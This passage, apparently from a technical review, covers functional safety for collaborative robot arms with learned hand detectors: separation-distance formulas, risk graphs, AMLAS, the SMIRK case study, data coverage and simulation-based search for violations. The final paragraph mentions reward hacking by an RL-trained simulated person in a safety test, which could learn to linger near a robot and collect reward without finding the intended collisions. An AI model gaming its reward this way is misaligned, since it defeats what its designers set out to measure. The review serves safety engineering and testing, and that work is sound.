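The total is 1.17 metres, which is a low estimate. Svarny and colleagues use half the arm's speed to calculate the braking distance because the arm slows down as it stops, and they acknowledge that the specification is more conservative. At full speed, the braking term is 0.43 metres and the total is 1.38 metres. They also use a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, sets 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm.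 Using both the full arm speed and 2 m/s gives a total of 1.59 metres.

The two zeros are also debatable. Svarny and colleagues set $C$ to zero because nobody could enter their workspace undetected, which would not be true of a cell where the arm can hide a hand from the camera. In place of $Z_d$ they add an allowance for the size of the body around each joint, which raises the distance between the gripper and a wrist to 1.33 metres but does not cover errors in the camera's measurements.

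More than two thirds of the 1.17 metres comes from the person's movement, so stopping the arm sooner can reduce the distance more than slowing it down. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) describes an arm that moves at 5 m/s but reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100 milliseconds. It needs only 0.236 metres, before adding $C$ and $Z_d$.

The assumed human speed matters just as much. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculates a safety zone of about 0.35 metres for a slow arm, assuming that people in the small workspace move towards the robot at no more than 0.8 m/s. If a hand could reach in at 2 m/s, the same calculation would give about 0.63 metres. The risk entry for the sorting arm allows human speeds of up to 2 m/s, so a safety zone based on a lower speed would be too small for some of the tests.

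A learned component's computing time adds to the reaction time, and its errors in locating a hand belong in $Z_d$. But no term covers a hand that the network misses completely, because the formula applies only if the sensor eventually detects the person. The test must therefore calculate the distance using the true positions in the simulator. If it used the network's output, a missed hand would look like an empty belt and the test would pass.

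The condition also needs a time limit. A correctly working arm starts to stop only after an approaching worker is closer than $S_p$, so the rule "distance below *x*" alone can flag it. One remedy is to count a violation only if the arm is still moving after its permitted reaction and stopping time, which is 0.53 seconds for the KUKA arm.

The formula is now mandatory for anyone who claims to follow ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot cells. The 2025 revision incorporated most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2025), and *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces the distance formulas to Annex L, which is normative. The limits on force and pressure for robots that may touch people are in an informative annex, although the main text refers to them.

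In the new edition, ISO also stresses that only an application can be collaborative, and it avoids the term "collaborative robot". The RiskML entry is consistent with this because it describes a situation in a particular cell. An arm that is safe when sorting foam blocks could be dangerous when sorting knives.

### What other notations can express

The RiskML entry does not show how several causes combine. Engineers can show this with a *fault tree*, which starts from an unwanted event and works back through its causes, joining them with AND and OR. Suppose the arm hits a reaching hand if the network misses the hand OR the brake fails. With invented probabilities of 1 in 1,000 for the miss and 1 in 100,000 for the brake failure, the total is about 1.01 in 1,000, so a better brake would hardly help. Suppose engineers then add a pressure mat that also fails once in 1,000 reaches. The arm now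 gets no stop signal only if the network AND the mat both fail, which happens once in a million reaches if the failures are independent, so the brake becomes the main concern.

Each basic cause in a fault tree has a single probability. If a miss rate changes with the light, engineers must either average it or draw a separate tree for each lighting condition. Standard trees are also poorly suited to timing and to accidents in which every part works as specified, such as the premature restart when the arm hides a hand. Burton and McDermid consider fault trees and FMEA "no longer sufficient" for complex automated systems. Both methods remain useful for the brake and its wiring, whose failures are easier to list and count.

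A *bow-tie diagram* puts the loss of control in the middle, with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and barriers interrupting the lines that connect them. For the arm, the centre is "a hand is within the stopping distance of the moving arm". The barriers on the left include a lamp and a brake inspection, and those on the right include a padded gripper and a limit on force. The diagram makes it easy to put someone in charge of each barrier. In its basic form it has no probabilities, and it can make barriers look independent when one power cut would disable two of them.

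A *Bayesian network* handles dependence better. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. For the arm, one chain might run from the shift to the light level to a missed hand. In the earlier winter-evening example, 30% of scenes are dim, the detector misses 10% of hands in dim light, and the overall miss rate is 3.07%. A Bayesian network can also be used to infer causes from effects. If the detector has missed a hand, the probability that the light was dim is 0.03 / 0.0307, or about 98%.

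The tables take the most work, because a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows, and somebody has to find or guess a number for each. The arrows also can't form a loop, although the arm and the worker constantly react to each other. Modellers can represent this by repeating the variables for each moment in time, but that makes the network much larger.

A *risk matrix* is a grid with bands of severity on one side and bands of likelihood on the other. It helps people in a meeting decide what to discuss first, but it discards most of the detail. If one band covers 1 to 10 events a year, an event that happens nine times a year gets the same rating as one that happens once. Splitting a risk can also make it look smaller. If an entry with two events a year is split into ten entries with 0.2 each, they all fall in a lower band, although the worker is in the same danger.

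### Risk graphs and integrity levels

The *risk graph* in ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, answers a narrower question: how reliable must a safety function be? The designer makes three choices, which Certifico sets out as follows:

- Is the injury slight, or is it serious and normally irreversible?
- Is exposure rare or short, or is it frequent or long?
- Can the person avoid the harm under specific conditions, or is that scarcely possible?

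Together these choices give a required performance level (PL) from *a*, the least demanding, to *e*. The sorting arm could crush a finger, and hands are over the belt all day, so the required level is PL d if the worker has a chance to pull away and PL e if not.

The safety integrity level (SIL) is a similar scale from a related family of standards. *Standards Functional Safety and Risk Assessment*, a poster from the safety equipment maker Pilz, shows the scoring in IEC 62061. The designer adds separate scores for frequency of exposure, probability of the hazardous event and difficulty of avoidance, then considers the sum together with severity. Unlike the three choices above, this method requires the designer to score the event's probability directly, using a number that may not exist yet.

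Each level covers a range of average rates of dangerous failure per hour of operation. For example, according to IDEC, a maker of safety components, PL a means a rate of at least 1 in 100,000 and less than 1 in 10,000.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | None |
| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 1 |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 |
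| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 2 |
| e | Below $10^{-7}$ | 3 |

Moving from PL d to PL e makes the upper limit ten times stricter. For the arm, which level applies depends entirely on someone's opinion of whether a worker can pull a hand back in time.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 leaves less room for such disagreements by listing default levels for common safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the default is PL d or SIL 2 for a protective stop, such as braking for a hand, and PL c or SIL 1 for an emergency stop. A designer may depart from a default after a more comprehensive risk assessment. ISO's table of contents marks the annex with these levels as normative, although IBF Solutions calls it informative.

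The failure rates suit hardware. ISO (2026) has published a technical report on calculating them with Markov models, in which parts move between states such as "working" and "failed". In a draft of the report, ISO notes that these models assume constant rates and that users must check whether this holds for their system. A constant rate may be a reasonable assumption for a relay in mid-life, but a hand detector's misses depend on light and clothing, so they can be rare all morning and frequent after sunset. A PL d rating for the controller and the brake therefore does not show that the camera will detect the hand. Whether any amount of testing could demonstrate such a rate for a neural network is a separate question.

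### Where the likelihood comes from

The likelihood in a risk entry can come from several sources, some much better than others. Manufacturers of relays and brakes have failure records from many similar parts. Engineers can measure how often people are near the robot once the cell exists. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) does this by tracking people with a camera and mapping where they spend time. This gives a measured exposure figure for that cell, but a new task or a rearranged bench would make it out of date.

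A newly trained hand detector has no comparable record. In the approach of Camilli and colleagues, the likelihood initially follows from thresholds and probability distributions that the modeller chooses, and those choices can determine the result. Suppose the detector is unreliable below 300 lux, and the modeller knows only that illuminance lies between 100 and 10,000 lux. If every value in that range is equally likely, the light is below 300 lux 2% of the time. If the logarithm of illuminance is uniformly distributed instead, so that 100 to 1,000 lux is as likely as 1,000 to 10,000, the figure is 24%. Both assumptions seem neutral and neither uses any data, but the results differ by a factor of twelve. A light meter left in the cell for a few weeks would show how often the light actually falls below 300 lux.

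Camilli and colleagues treat impact as high unless the modeller specifies otherwise. This is cautious, but if every impact is high, the ranking of risks depends only on their likelihoods, which are the least reliable numbers in the model before testing.

Burton and McDermid distinguish between uncertainty that people can express as a probability and uncertainty they can only describe as a plausible scenario. "The network misses a dark sleeve at dusk" starts as a scenario. Until simulations of the cell provide a first estimate, an accurate entry would list its likelihood as unknown, or as a wide range with a note of who guessed it and why.

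## How does a system-level risk become a requirement on the learned component?

The developers who train the robot arm's network work with images, so they can't use the goal "contact does not happen" directly. They need a target they can measure on images. The usual target is accuracy, and a project might require 95%. Accuracy helps developers compare networks, but it doesn't measure how often the arm will hit a hand.

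Accuracy counts harmless and dangerous errors equally, and it doesn't reflect when they happen. Failing to detect a hand is the arm's most dangerous perception error, but a miss in a single frame is usually harmless because harm typically requires several consecutive misses at the wrong moment.

### Five missed frames

Suppose the camera takes 20 frames a second, a worker approaches at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves towards the worker at 1 m/s. The gap closes at 2.6 m/s, or 0.13 metres per frame. One missed frame therefore shrinks the gap by another 0.13 metres before the arm brakes. Five in a row shrink it by 0.65 metres, more than half of the 1.17-metre separation distance that Svarny and colleagues calculated for their arm.

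Now suppose the network misses a hand in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in five given consecutive frames is

$$0.05^5 \approx 3 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about 3 in 10 million. But the dark sleeve that caused the first miss is still there a twentieth of a second later. If each miss makes the next one 80% likely, the probability is

$$0.05 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.02$$

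or about 2%. With a hand constantly in view, the first network would produce a run of five or more misses about once every 47 hours. The second would do so nearly 300 times an hour, although both detect the hand in 95% of frames.

A requirement for the hand detector therefore has to limit consecutive misses and name the conditions in which the limit applies. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, ask for a detection range for each scenario, with bounds on uncertainty and timing, and for a list of features that may affect detection, such as clothing, lighting and how much of a person is hidden. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, use the term "precise claims" for statements that turn a safety requirement into a measurable property of a model. They describe writing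 such claims as a great challenge.

### From a crash to a missed frame

One method for deriving such a requirement comes from Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*. They start with a crash rate that the designers of a self-driving car are willing to accept and divide it among the situations in which a perception error could cause a crash. For each situation, they bound the crash probability with a product of three factors:

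$$P(\text{crash}) \le P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{error pattern} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{both})$$

An error pattern is a sequence of perception errors long enough to make the car do something dangerous. Only the middle factor depends much on the learned component, so developers can retrain the network without redoing the rest of the analysis.

In their worked example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h and detects it with a laser scanner and a neural network, at 10 frames a second. They found from physics and simulation that the car could crash if it stopped braking for 0.48 seconds, or about five frames. The car's tracker drops a detected vehicle only after nine consecutive misses, so the network must miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames to cause a crash. Braking takes at most 55 frames, so the error pattern is 14 or more misses in 55 frames.

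They measured the miss rate separately for ordinary and crowded scenes in KITTI, a public set of driving data from Karlsruhe. They used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval to allow for sampling error.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting bound on 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 0.001% | 0.2% |

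The bound is about 1 in 10,000 approaches when each kind of scene is weighted by how common it is. Salay and colleagues assume an intersection every 500 metres and a stopped vehicle at each one, so the bound allows one such crash in roughly 5,000 kilometres. That rate would be unacceptable on a real road, but the calculation is deliberately pessimistic and treats every occurrence of the error pattern as a crash.

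Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the bound, even though the network missed slightly fewer vehicles in them, because 67 frames leave so much uncertainty. Collecting more crowded scenes would therefore lower the bound faster than improving the network. The table probably understates the problem, because a miss rate of 4.5% in 67 frames means three misses, which is too few for the normal approximation behind the 11% upper bound. An exact binomial calculation gives about 15%, and raises the chance of 14 misses from 0.2% to nearly 4%.

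The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for unusual cars, because a network that misses such a car once will probably miss it in every later frame. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 had a shape the network never recognised, that alone would add a risk ten times the bound.

The same method works for the robot arm. Suppose the safety zone has enough margin for four missed frames but not for five. The worker reaches into the arm's path 2,000 times a shift. When the arm fails to brake, the worker pulls back in time nine times out of ten. If the company will tolerate one contact in 10,000 shifts, the network may miss five frames at the critical moment in at most one reach in 2 million. These figures are invented, but they produce a requirement that developers can test. The network with independent misses meets it, and the one whose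 misses persist exceeds the limit by a factor of about 40,000.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The method of Salay and colleagues gives developers a numerical target, but they also need a procedure for building a network that meets it and for recording the evidence. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York provide one in AMLAS, which has six stages and 34 numbered artefacts (documents, data sets and other products that an assessor can inspect). The table applies AMLAS to the arm.

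| Stage | What the engineers do | Main artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirement the hand detector must meet, given the rest of the cell | Allocated safety requirements |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn it into measurable limits, such as the limit on runs of misses | Machine-learning safety requirements and the results of validating them |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the images | Data requirements with a justification, three data sets, a generation log and validation results |
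| 4. Learning | Train candidate networks and choose one | The model, a development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Have independent people test the chosen network on images its developers have never seen | Verification results and a log |
| 6. Deployment | Install the network in the cell and test the whole system | Log of erroneous behaviour and integration test results |

Each stage also produces part of the safety argument. The stages repeat, so if verification fails, the team may go back to collect more images or rewrite a requirement.

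In the first stage, the requirement doesn't mention machine learning. For the arm, it might be "report a hand early enough for the arm to stop". If a pressure mat can also stop the arm, the engineers can set a looser requirement for the network. In the second stage, they translate the requirement into limits on performance and robustness, meaning that the network still works when the light, the sleeve or the hand's position changes. They can validate the limits by simulating a detector that only just meets them and checking whether the simulated arm still stops in time. But if the simulation treats every miss as independent, the check will pass limits that are too loose.

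Under the data requirements, images must be relevant, complete, accurately labelled and balanced. Pictures from a camera at a different height may not be relevant, and a complete set covers the expected range of conditions. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect the verification images to look for realistic ways to make the network fail. The developers must not see these images, because they could train the network to pass those particular cases without fixing the general weakness.

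Verification can include mathematical proof as well as testing. A proof might show that the network's output for a given image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues warn that such a proof provides little evidence of how the network will perform in rain.

In the last stage, the engineers design the system to cope with the errors that remain. One of Hawkins and colleagues' examples is a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of frames and takes a majority vote over several. With five frames and independent errors, the vote would be right about 94% of the time. If every error persisted through all five frames, the vote would be right only 80% of the time. Voting would also delay the arm's braking, because at least three frames would need to show a detected hand. At 20 frames a second, the gap would shrink by 0.26 metres between the first and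 the third.

AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input from the wider safety process, so a team can complete all six stages with a target that nobody derived from a hazard. It also focuses on networks that finish learning before they enter service, but the sorting component in Bolzano learns during the shift.

Engineers have nevertheless used AMLAS and related methods on several driving systems. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) lists a component of Baidu's Apollo software that predicts how other road users will move, and small research vehicles trained by reinforcement learning. The paper itself covers a newer kind of driving model that also takes instructions in ordinary language. A car with such a model needs a requirement to refuse dangerous instructions, such as being told to reverse when somebody is behind it, and a limit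 on missed frames doesn't cover this.

### SMIRK, a worked example

The most openly documented use of AMLAS is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published its code, data and all 34 AMLAS artefacts. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that look unlike the training data. If the object passes both checks and a few plausibility rules, the car brakes fully.

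The operating domain is deliberately limited to a rural road on a clear day, with a top speed of 70 km/h, at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. The hazard analysis identified two dangers, failing to brake for a pedestrian and braking for no reason. The team considered the second potentially fatal too, because the driver could do nothing about it.

The team simulated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. They used three of the simulator's eight human figures in the training data, two in the internal tests and three in the verification data, so the independent testers tried the network on figures that had not appeared in its training or internal tests. The verification set contained 208,884 images.

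| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

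Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete component meets all the requirements, but the last row shows that it fails one. The component must miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in 99% of five-frame sequences, so at most 1% of sequences may fail. The test allowed 3% to fail, and 2.3% did. The pedestrian detector alone meets this requirement but produces too many false detections, so neither version meets every requirement as written.

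The misses also cluster. The detector alone missed about 0.14% of the pedestrians within 80 metres. If these misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more, but the measured share was about 70 times higher. Most of the misses seem to involve pedestrians at the edge of the picture, who may be about to step in front of the car. The detector missed 165 pedestrians within 50 metres and 165 at the edge of the picture, so these are probably the same cases.

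Adding the anomaly detector raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. More than 90% of the increase involved a construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data, whom the anomaly detector apparently treated as something other than a pedestrian. The component missed him in 3.8% of images, compared with 0.13% for the woman in business clothes. It passed because the 7% limit applies to the average. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object that it has rejected once. This prevents needless braking for a cone, but if SMIRK wrongly rejects a road worker once, it can keep missing him until the car reaches him.

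The limits have a weak basis. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an illustrative example in AMLAS and checked that it was achievable and worked in their simulations. They did not calculate it from an acceptable number of collisions. A single percentage also does not account for the pedestrian's distance. At 70 km/h and 10 frames a second, the car travels almost two metres per frame, so how many detections it can safely miss depends on how far away the pedestrian is.

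In whole-system tests of 25 scenarios with pedestrians, SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had barely slowed from 16 m/s at impact. No improvement to the network would have prevented this collision, because the distance was too short. Conversely, some of the network's errors were harmless. The scoring counted a detection as false if its box overlapped too little with the true box around the pedestrian, even though braking would have been correct.

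All of this happened in simulation, where the only objects on the road were those the team put there. The simple shapes are poor substitutes for deer, road signs and rubbish bags. Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. SMIRK is valuable because outsiders can check its requirements against the results, which companies rarely allow.

### What the newer standards add

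Since SMIRK, standards bodies have begun to describe this work in more detail. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, supplements the two car standards on malfunctions and functional insufficiencies. It covers how to derive safety requirements for an AI system, manage data sets over their lifetime and analyse the system's errors. According to Locherer and colleagues, it also includes an outline of the assurance argument.

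ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on functional safety and AI systems, applies across industries and classifies AI by two criteria. The first is how directly the AI affects safety. The arm's hand detector would rank high because its output determines whether the arm brakes. The second is whether existing safety standards are enough to develop and review the technology. They are enough for some simple models, which form the first class. In the second class, which probably includes the hand detector, they are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and find methods to check them. In the third class, engineers can't do this.

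TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives engineers information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC planned its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a technical specification with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor TR 5469 prescribes an acceptable miss rate, so a team must still derive one from its own hazards.

### Can the data be shown to cover the operating domain?

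Every requirement in this chain applies "in the operating domain", so the evidence depends on whether the test images represent that domain. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network that recognises 43 kinds of road sign. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are

$$43 \times 7 \times 7 \times 8 = 16{,}856$$

combinations. A systematic count would reveal, for example, that no image shows a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems can't achieve complete coverage, and they ask developers to identify the gaps and explain why they are tolerable.

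Testers need fewer images if they cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. For the road signs, 344 well-chosen images would be enough. Pairwise coverage is a special case of *k*-projection coverage, one of the measures that *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses to find missing test data. But if the robot arm's network fails only when a dark sleeve, a dark belt and dusk occur together, images that cover every pair could still miss the failure, because none of them has to include all three conditions.

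Even pairwise coverage is easy to get wrong. Borg and colleagues used it to reduce 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios to 25. These can't include every pair, although they report that these do, because six kinds of pedestrian and five walking directions already make 30 pairs. No scenario has a child heading straight for the car, and the only one where any pedestrian does so is the one that ended in a collision at almost full speed.

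Each combination of conditions also needs enough test images to estimate its miss rate. One image of a dark sleeve at dusk fills a cell in the table, but the network could detect that sleeve and still miss 20% of dark sleeves at dusk. The overall miss rate in use also depends on the operational profile, which is how often each condition occurs.

Sahu and Carlan look for images on which the network is likely to fail. They tried this with a stop-sign detector and a network that finds railway tracks. In both cases, measured performance fell when they added these images to the test set, so the original test sets had made the networks look better than they were. They acknowledge that many possible inputs remain untested and that there is no guarantee of how the network will behave on them.

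The hardest gap to find in a dataset is a feature that nobody listed. SMIRK's developers could claim good coverage of pedestrians partly because they used the simulator's catalogue to define which pedestrians were in the operating domain. All the children in that catalogue are boys, and all the road workers are men. No such catalogue exists for real roads, so developers can only show that their data covers the features they chose.

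Operating the system doesn't automatically expose the gaps either. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, note that a vehicle can't directly measure its probability of missing a pedestrian. They suggest substitutes such as the network's estimated uncertainty, the weather and the time of day. Watching real shifts at the conveyor belt would reveal only the missing features that came up during those shifts.

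## What does a simulated search for violations show?

A test on stored images can only measure how the robot arm's network handles recorded scenes. In a closed-loop test, the network's output moves the arm, and the arm's movement changes what the camera records next. Engineers usually run such tests in a simulator, because a real arm could injure someone if it failed. They still have to choose what to simulate. Peldszus, Berger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, a review of 247 papers on robot testing, that robots face so many possible situations that failures are hard to anticipate when designing tests. One response is to use an optimisation algorithm to search for failures.

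### How the search works

The search is a loop with four steps:

1. The algorithm picks a value for each domain feature, such as 300 lux, a hand speed of 1.2 m/s and a belt speed of 0.1 m/s.
2. The simulator runs the whole cell with these values and renders the camera images. The network processes the images, and its output controls the simulated arm.
3. A script calculates how close the run came to a violation.
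4. The algorithm uses this score to choose the next values, and the loop repeats until the budget of simulations runs out.

For the separation distance, the score could be

$$m = \min_t \left[d(t) - x(t)\right]$$

where $d(t)$ is the true distance between the person and the arm at time $t$, and $x(t)$ is the width of the safety zone at that moment. A negative $m$ means that the person was inside the zone. This score guides the search better than a simple pass or fail. If $m$ is 0.40 metres with a slow belt and 0.15 metres with a faster one, both runs pass, but the second is closer to a violation, so the algorithm can try faster belts next.

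Algorithms of this kind, called metaheuristics, need only the score, not equations describing the cell. That makes them suitable for a neural network, but they are not guaranteed to find the worst case.

### The faster belt and the hidden hand

Adigun and colleagues built their version of the sorting cell in CoppeliaSim, a robot simulator, and connected the search to it. In the violation they describe, the search had raised the belt speed from 0.1 to 0.5 m/s, which made the objects and the arm move faster. The safety zone grew with the arm's speed. The arm's timing no longer matched the objects', and the last object dropped off the end of the belt. At that moment the worker's left hand was very close to the arm and partly hidden from the camera.

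A test on stored images would probably have missed this, because the danger comes from the combination of the arm's position, the belt's speed and the camera's angle. As with the premature restart, the network can be right about every image while the arm endangers a hand hidden from view. Adigun and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on self-driving cars in which offline tests uncovered safety violations less effectively than closed-loop tests.

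Offline tests need far fewer resources, though, so it makes sense to use both. *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems*, a thesis on automated driving, examines whether offline results can reduce the resources needed for closed-loop testing. It also proposes SAMOTA, a search method that runs fewer full simulations by using a fast approximate model to predict their results.

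The belt example doesn't show how much the network contributed to the violation. A larger safety zone can turn a harmless hand position into a violation even if the network detects every hand. An engineer could check the network's contribution by repeating the run with the hand's true position sent to the controller instead of the network's output. If the violation remains, retraining the network won't remove it, but a slower belt might. If it disappears, moving the camera may help more than retraining, because a network can't detect a hand that doesn't appear in the image.

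### From failures to rules

A single violation can suggest a repair, but engineers also want to know which conditions are generally dangerous. Adigun and colleagues label each simulation "compliance" or "non-compliance" and fit a decision tree to the results. The tree splits the simulations at a threshold on one feature, then splits each group again, so that each final group is mostly compliant or mostly non-compliant. The branches leading to a mostly non-compliant group form a rule in ordinary terms.

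In the example, the first rule covers scenes below 100 lux, which engineers can prevent by guaranteeing enough light over the belt. Above 100 lux, only certain combinations of features raise the likelihood of a violation. Engineers can render extra images with these combinations and retrain the network on them.

Such rules are useful hypotheses, but they can be wrong because of which scenes the search tried. Suppose the search finds its first violation in a dark scene with a fast belt, then keeps both conditions while it varies the hand's position. Darkness and belt speed then separate the failures from the passes equally well, so the tree may put the wrong one in its rule. Two further simulations, one dark with a slow belt and one bright with a fast belt, would help to distinguish their effects. After any repair, the search has to start again, because the old failures are no longer a guide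 to where the system fails.

Adigun et al. and Camilli et al. both describe running "assurance cases" in a simulator, by which they mean executable scenarios. This terminology can also mislead, because such scenarios supply only one piece of evidence for an assurance case in the usual sense, and even a thousand successful ones don't amount to a safety argument.

### Many failures or many kinds of failure?

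The 2021 work demonstrated the process on an example. Adigun, Huck and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-driven Online Testing and Test Case Diversity Analysis for ML-enabled Critical Systems*, then compared search algorithms on a simulated collaborative robot. According to Felderer, in *Risk-Driven Testing and Certification in Simulated Environments*, a set of slides by one of the experimenters, they scored each simulation by the smallest distance between human and arm and by their relative speed. They tested four algorithms:

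- *Random search* draws every scene independently and serves as the baseline.
- A *genetic algorithm* combines and alters the most dangerous scenes found so far.
- An *evolutionary strategy* makes random changes to the most dangerous scenes and keeps the worst results.
- *Simulated annealing* moves from one scene to a similar one. It sometimes accepts a safer scene, so that it can escape from a dead end.

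Each algorithm ran 8,000 simulations, in 20 runs of 400. All three guided algorithms found more failures than random search, and the genetic algorithm found the most. The replication package contains the simulation file and the results of every test, so other researchers can check the counts.

If 500 violations all involve a hand under a fast arm, engineers have only one problem to fix. The team therefore grouped similar failures into clusters. For each failure, they ranked the domain features by how much they estimated each had contributed. The median difference between rankings was about 0.25 within a cluster and 0.65 between clusters, so failures in different clusters tended to have different explanations.

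The evolutionary strategy and simulated annealing produced more clusters of similar failures than the genetic algorithm, although they found fewer failures. Adigun, Huck and colleagues conclude that choosing an algorithm by its number of failures alone may be misleading. The number of clusters is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on how similar two failures must be to belong to the same cluster.

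Robot speed had the most influence on the results, followed by human speed and how long the robot and the human waited. Lighting mattered less, so Felderer infers that the vision component is fairly robust to changes in light. This inference is weak because lighting will seem unimportant if a fast arm causes a violation in almost any light, even when the network detects hands badly in the dark. Lighting's apparent importance also depends on the range of light levels that the search covers. Keeping the movements fixed and varying only the light would be a better test.

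### Workers who make mistakes

Most of these features describe how fast people and machines move, but a worker can also do things in the wrong order. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) searches through different orders of a worker's actions. The simulated worker fetches parts for a robot arm while an automated vehicle carries finished parts away. The worker can walk to the other station, pick up a part, wait or put a part down. Six actions in a row give $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible sequences. Simple workflow rules, such as not putting down a part before picking one up, reduce these to 266.

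For each sequence, the search can also vary the worker's walking speed and where the worker places the part. The risk score is zero if the robot moves slowly, rises as a fast-moving robot gets closer to the worker, and jumps when they touch. A sequence counts as hazardous if the collision force can exceed 70% of the permitted limit.

Huck and colleagues deliberately built safety flaws into the system and compared three searches. The table gives the average number of hazardous sequences each found over ten runs.

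| Search | 300 simulations | 500 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 26.7 |
| Riskiest sequences first | 16.9 | 34.0 |
| Random choice that favours risky sequences | 11.9 | 23.7 |

The second search probably needed 500 simulations to beat random search because it first uses up to 60% of its simulations to try each sequence once, starting with those closest to the planned workflow. With 500 simulations, it can try all 266 sequences and use the remaining 234 simulations on the riskiest ones. With 300, it tries only 180 sequences, so it never reaches the more unusual mistakes. The hazards it found with 300 simulations were closer to the planned workflow, with an average of 2.6 errors compared with 3.0 for random search. That may make them more useful, because small mistakes are probably more common than large ones.

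Huck and colleagues did not run an exhaustive search for comparison, so the share of hazardous sequences their search found is unknown. They state that their method can find violations but cannot guarantee safety. The simulated worker always takes the expected path between stations, so the search can't find a hazard that depends on the worker taking a shortcut.

### Does guided search beat random testing?

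Lesage and Alexander (2021), in *SASSI*, found almost no benefit from guidance in another robot cell. An arm carries parts between a workbench and a welder, and a sensor is supposed to stop it when a person enters the cell. They measured *situation coverage*, the share of relevant situations, and combinations of them, that the tests produce. The situations came from an STPA of the cell and included "the arm is moving" and "something is obstructing the cell".

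Lesage and Alexander ran 1,000 simulations with each of six search configurations. All six, including random search, triggered every hazard and unsafe control action on the monitored list and covered about 55% of all pairs of conditions. Full coverage was impossible because some pairs would require the worker to be in two places at once. Only one of the six found any test configuration that triggered nothing on the list. Guiding the search helps little when almost every test fails, and they acknowledge that a safer cell would give a better comparison.

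Their simulations were more useful for checking the hazard analysis. Some hazards occurred without any of the monitored unsafe control actions. For example, a person could collide with a stationary arm, but the STPA had no controller for the person's movements and so no matching unsafe action. Some of these collisions may be artefacts, because the simulated person stays in one place during each run and may have started in contact with the arm. But people can walk into a stopped arm, so the analysis did have a gap. The simulations also showed that the arm could reach outside the cell and hit someone at the workbench.

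A stronger form of guidance uses reinforcement learning to train a simulated person to cause accidents. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, connecting a mobile factory robot's real control code to a simulator. The better of their two versions found more collisions than random testing in 24 of 27 comparisons. In one collision, the simulated person exploited a gap between the areas covered by the robot's laser scanners.

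The learned search found only a few more types of collision than random testing. In total, across nine combinations of starting position and scanner setting, it found 62 of 78 possible types, and random testing found 59. The better version of the search received a reward only for the most dangerous moment of each run. The other version received a reward for danger at every moment, which can encourage the simulated person to stay near the moving robot without hitting it. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a learning program earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

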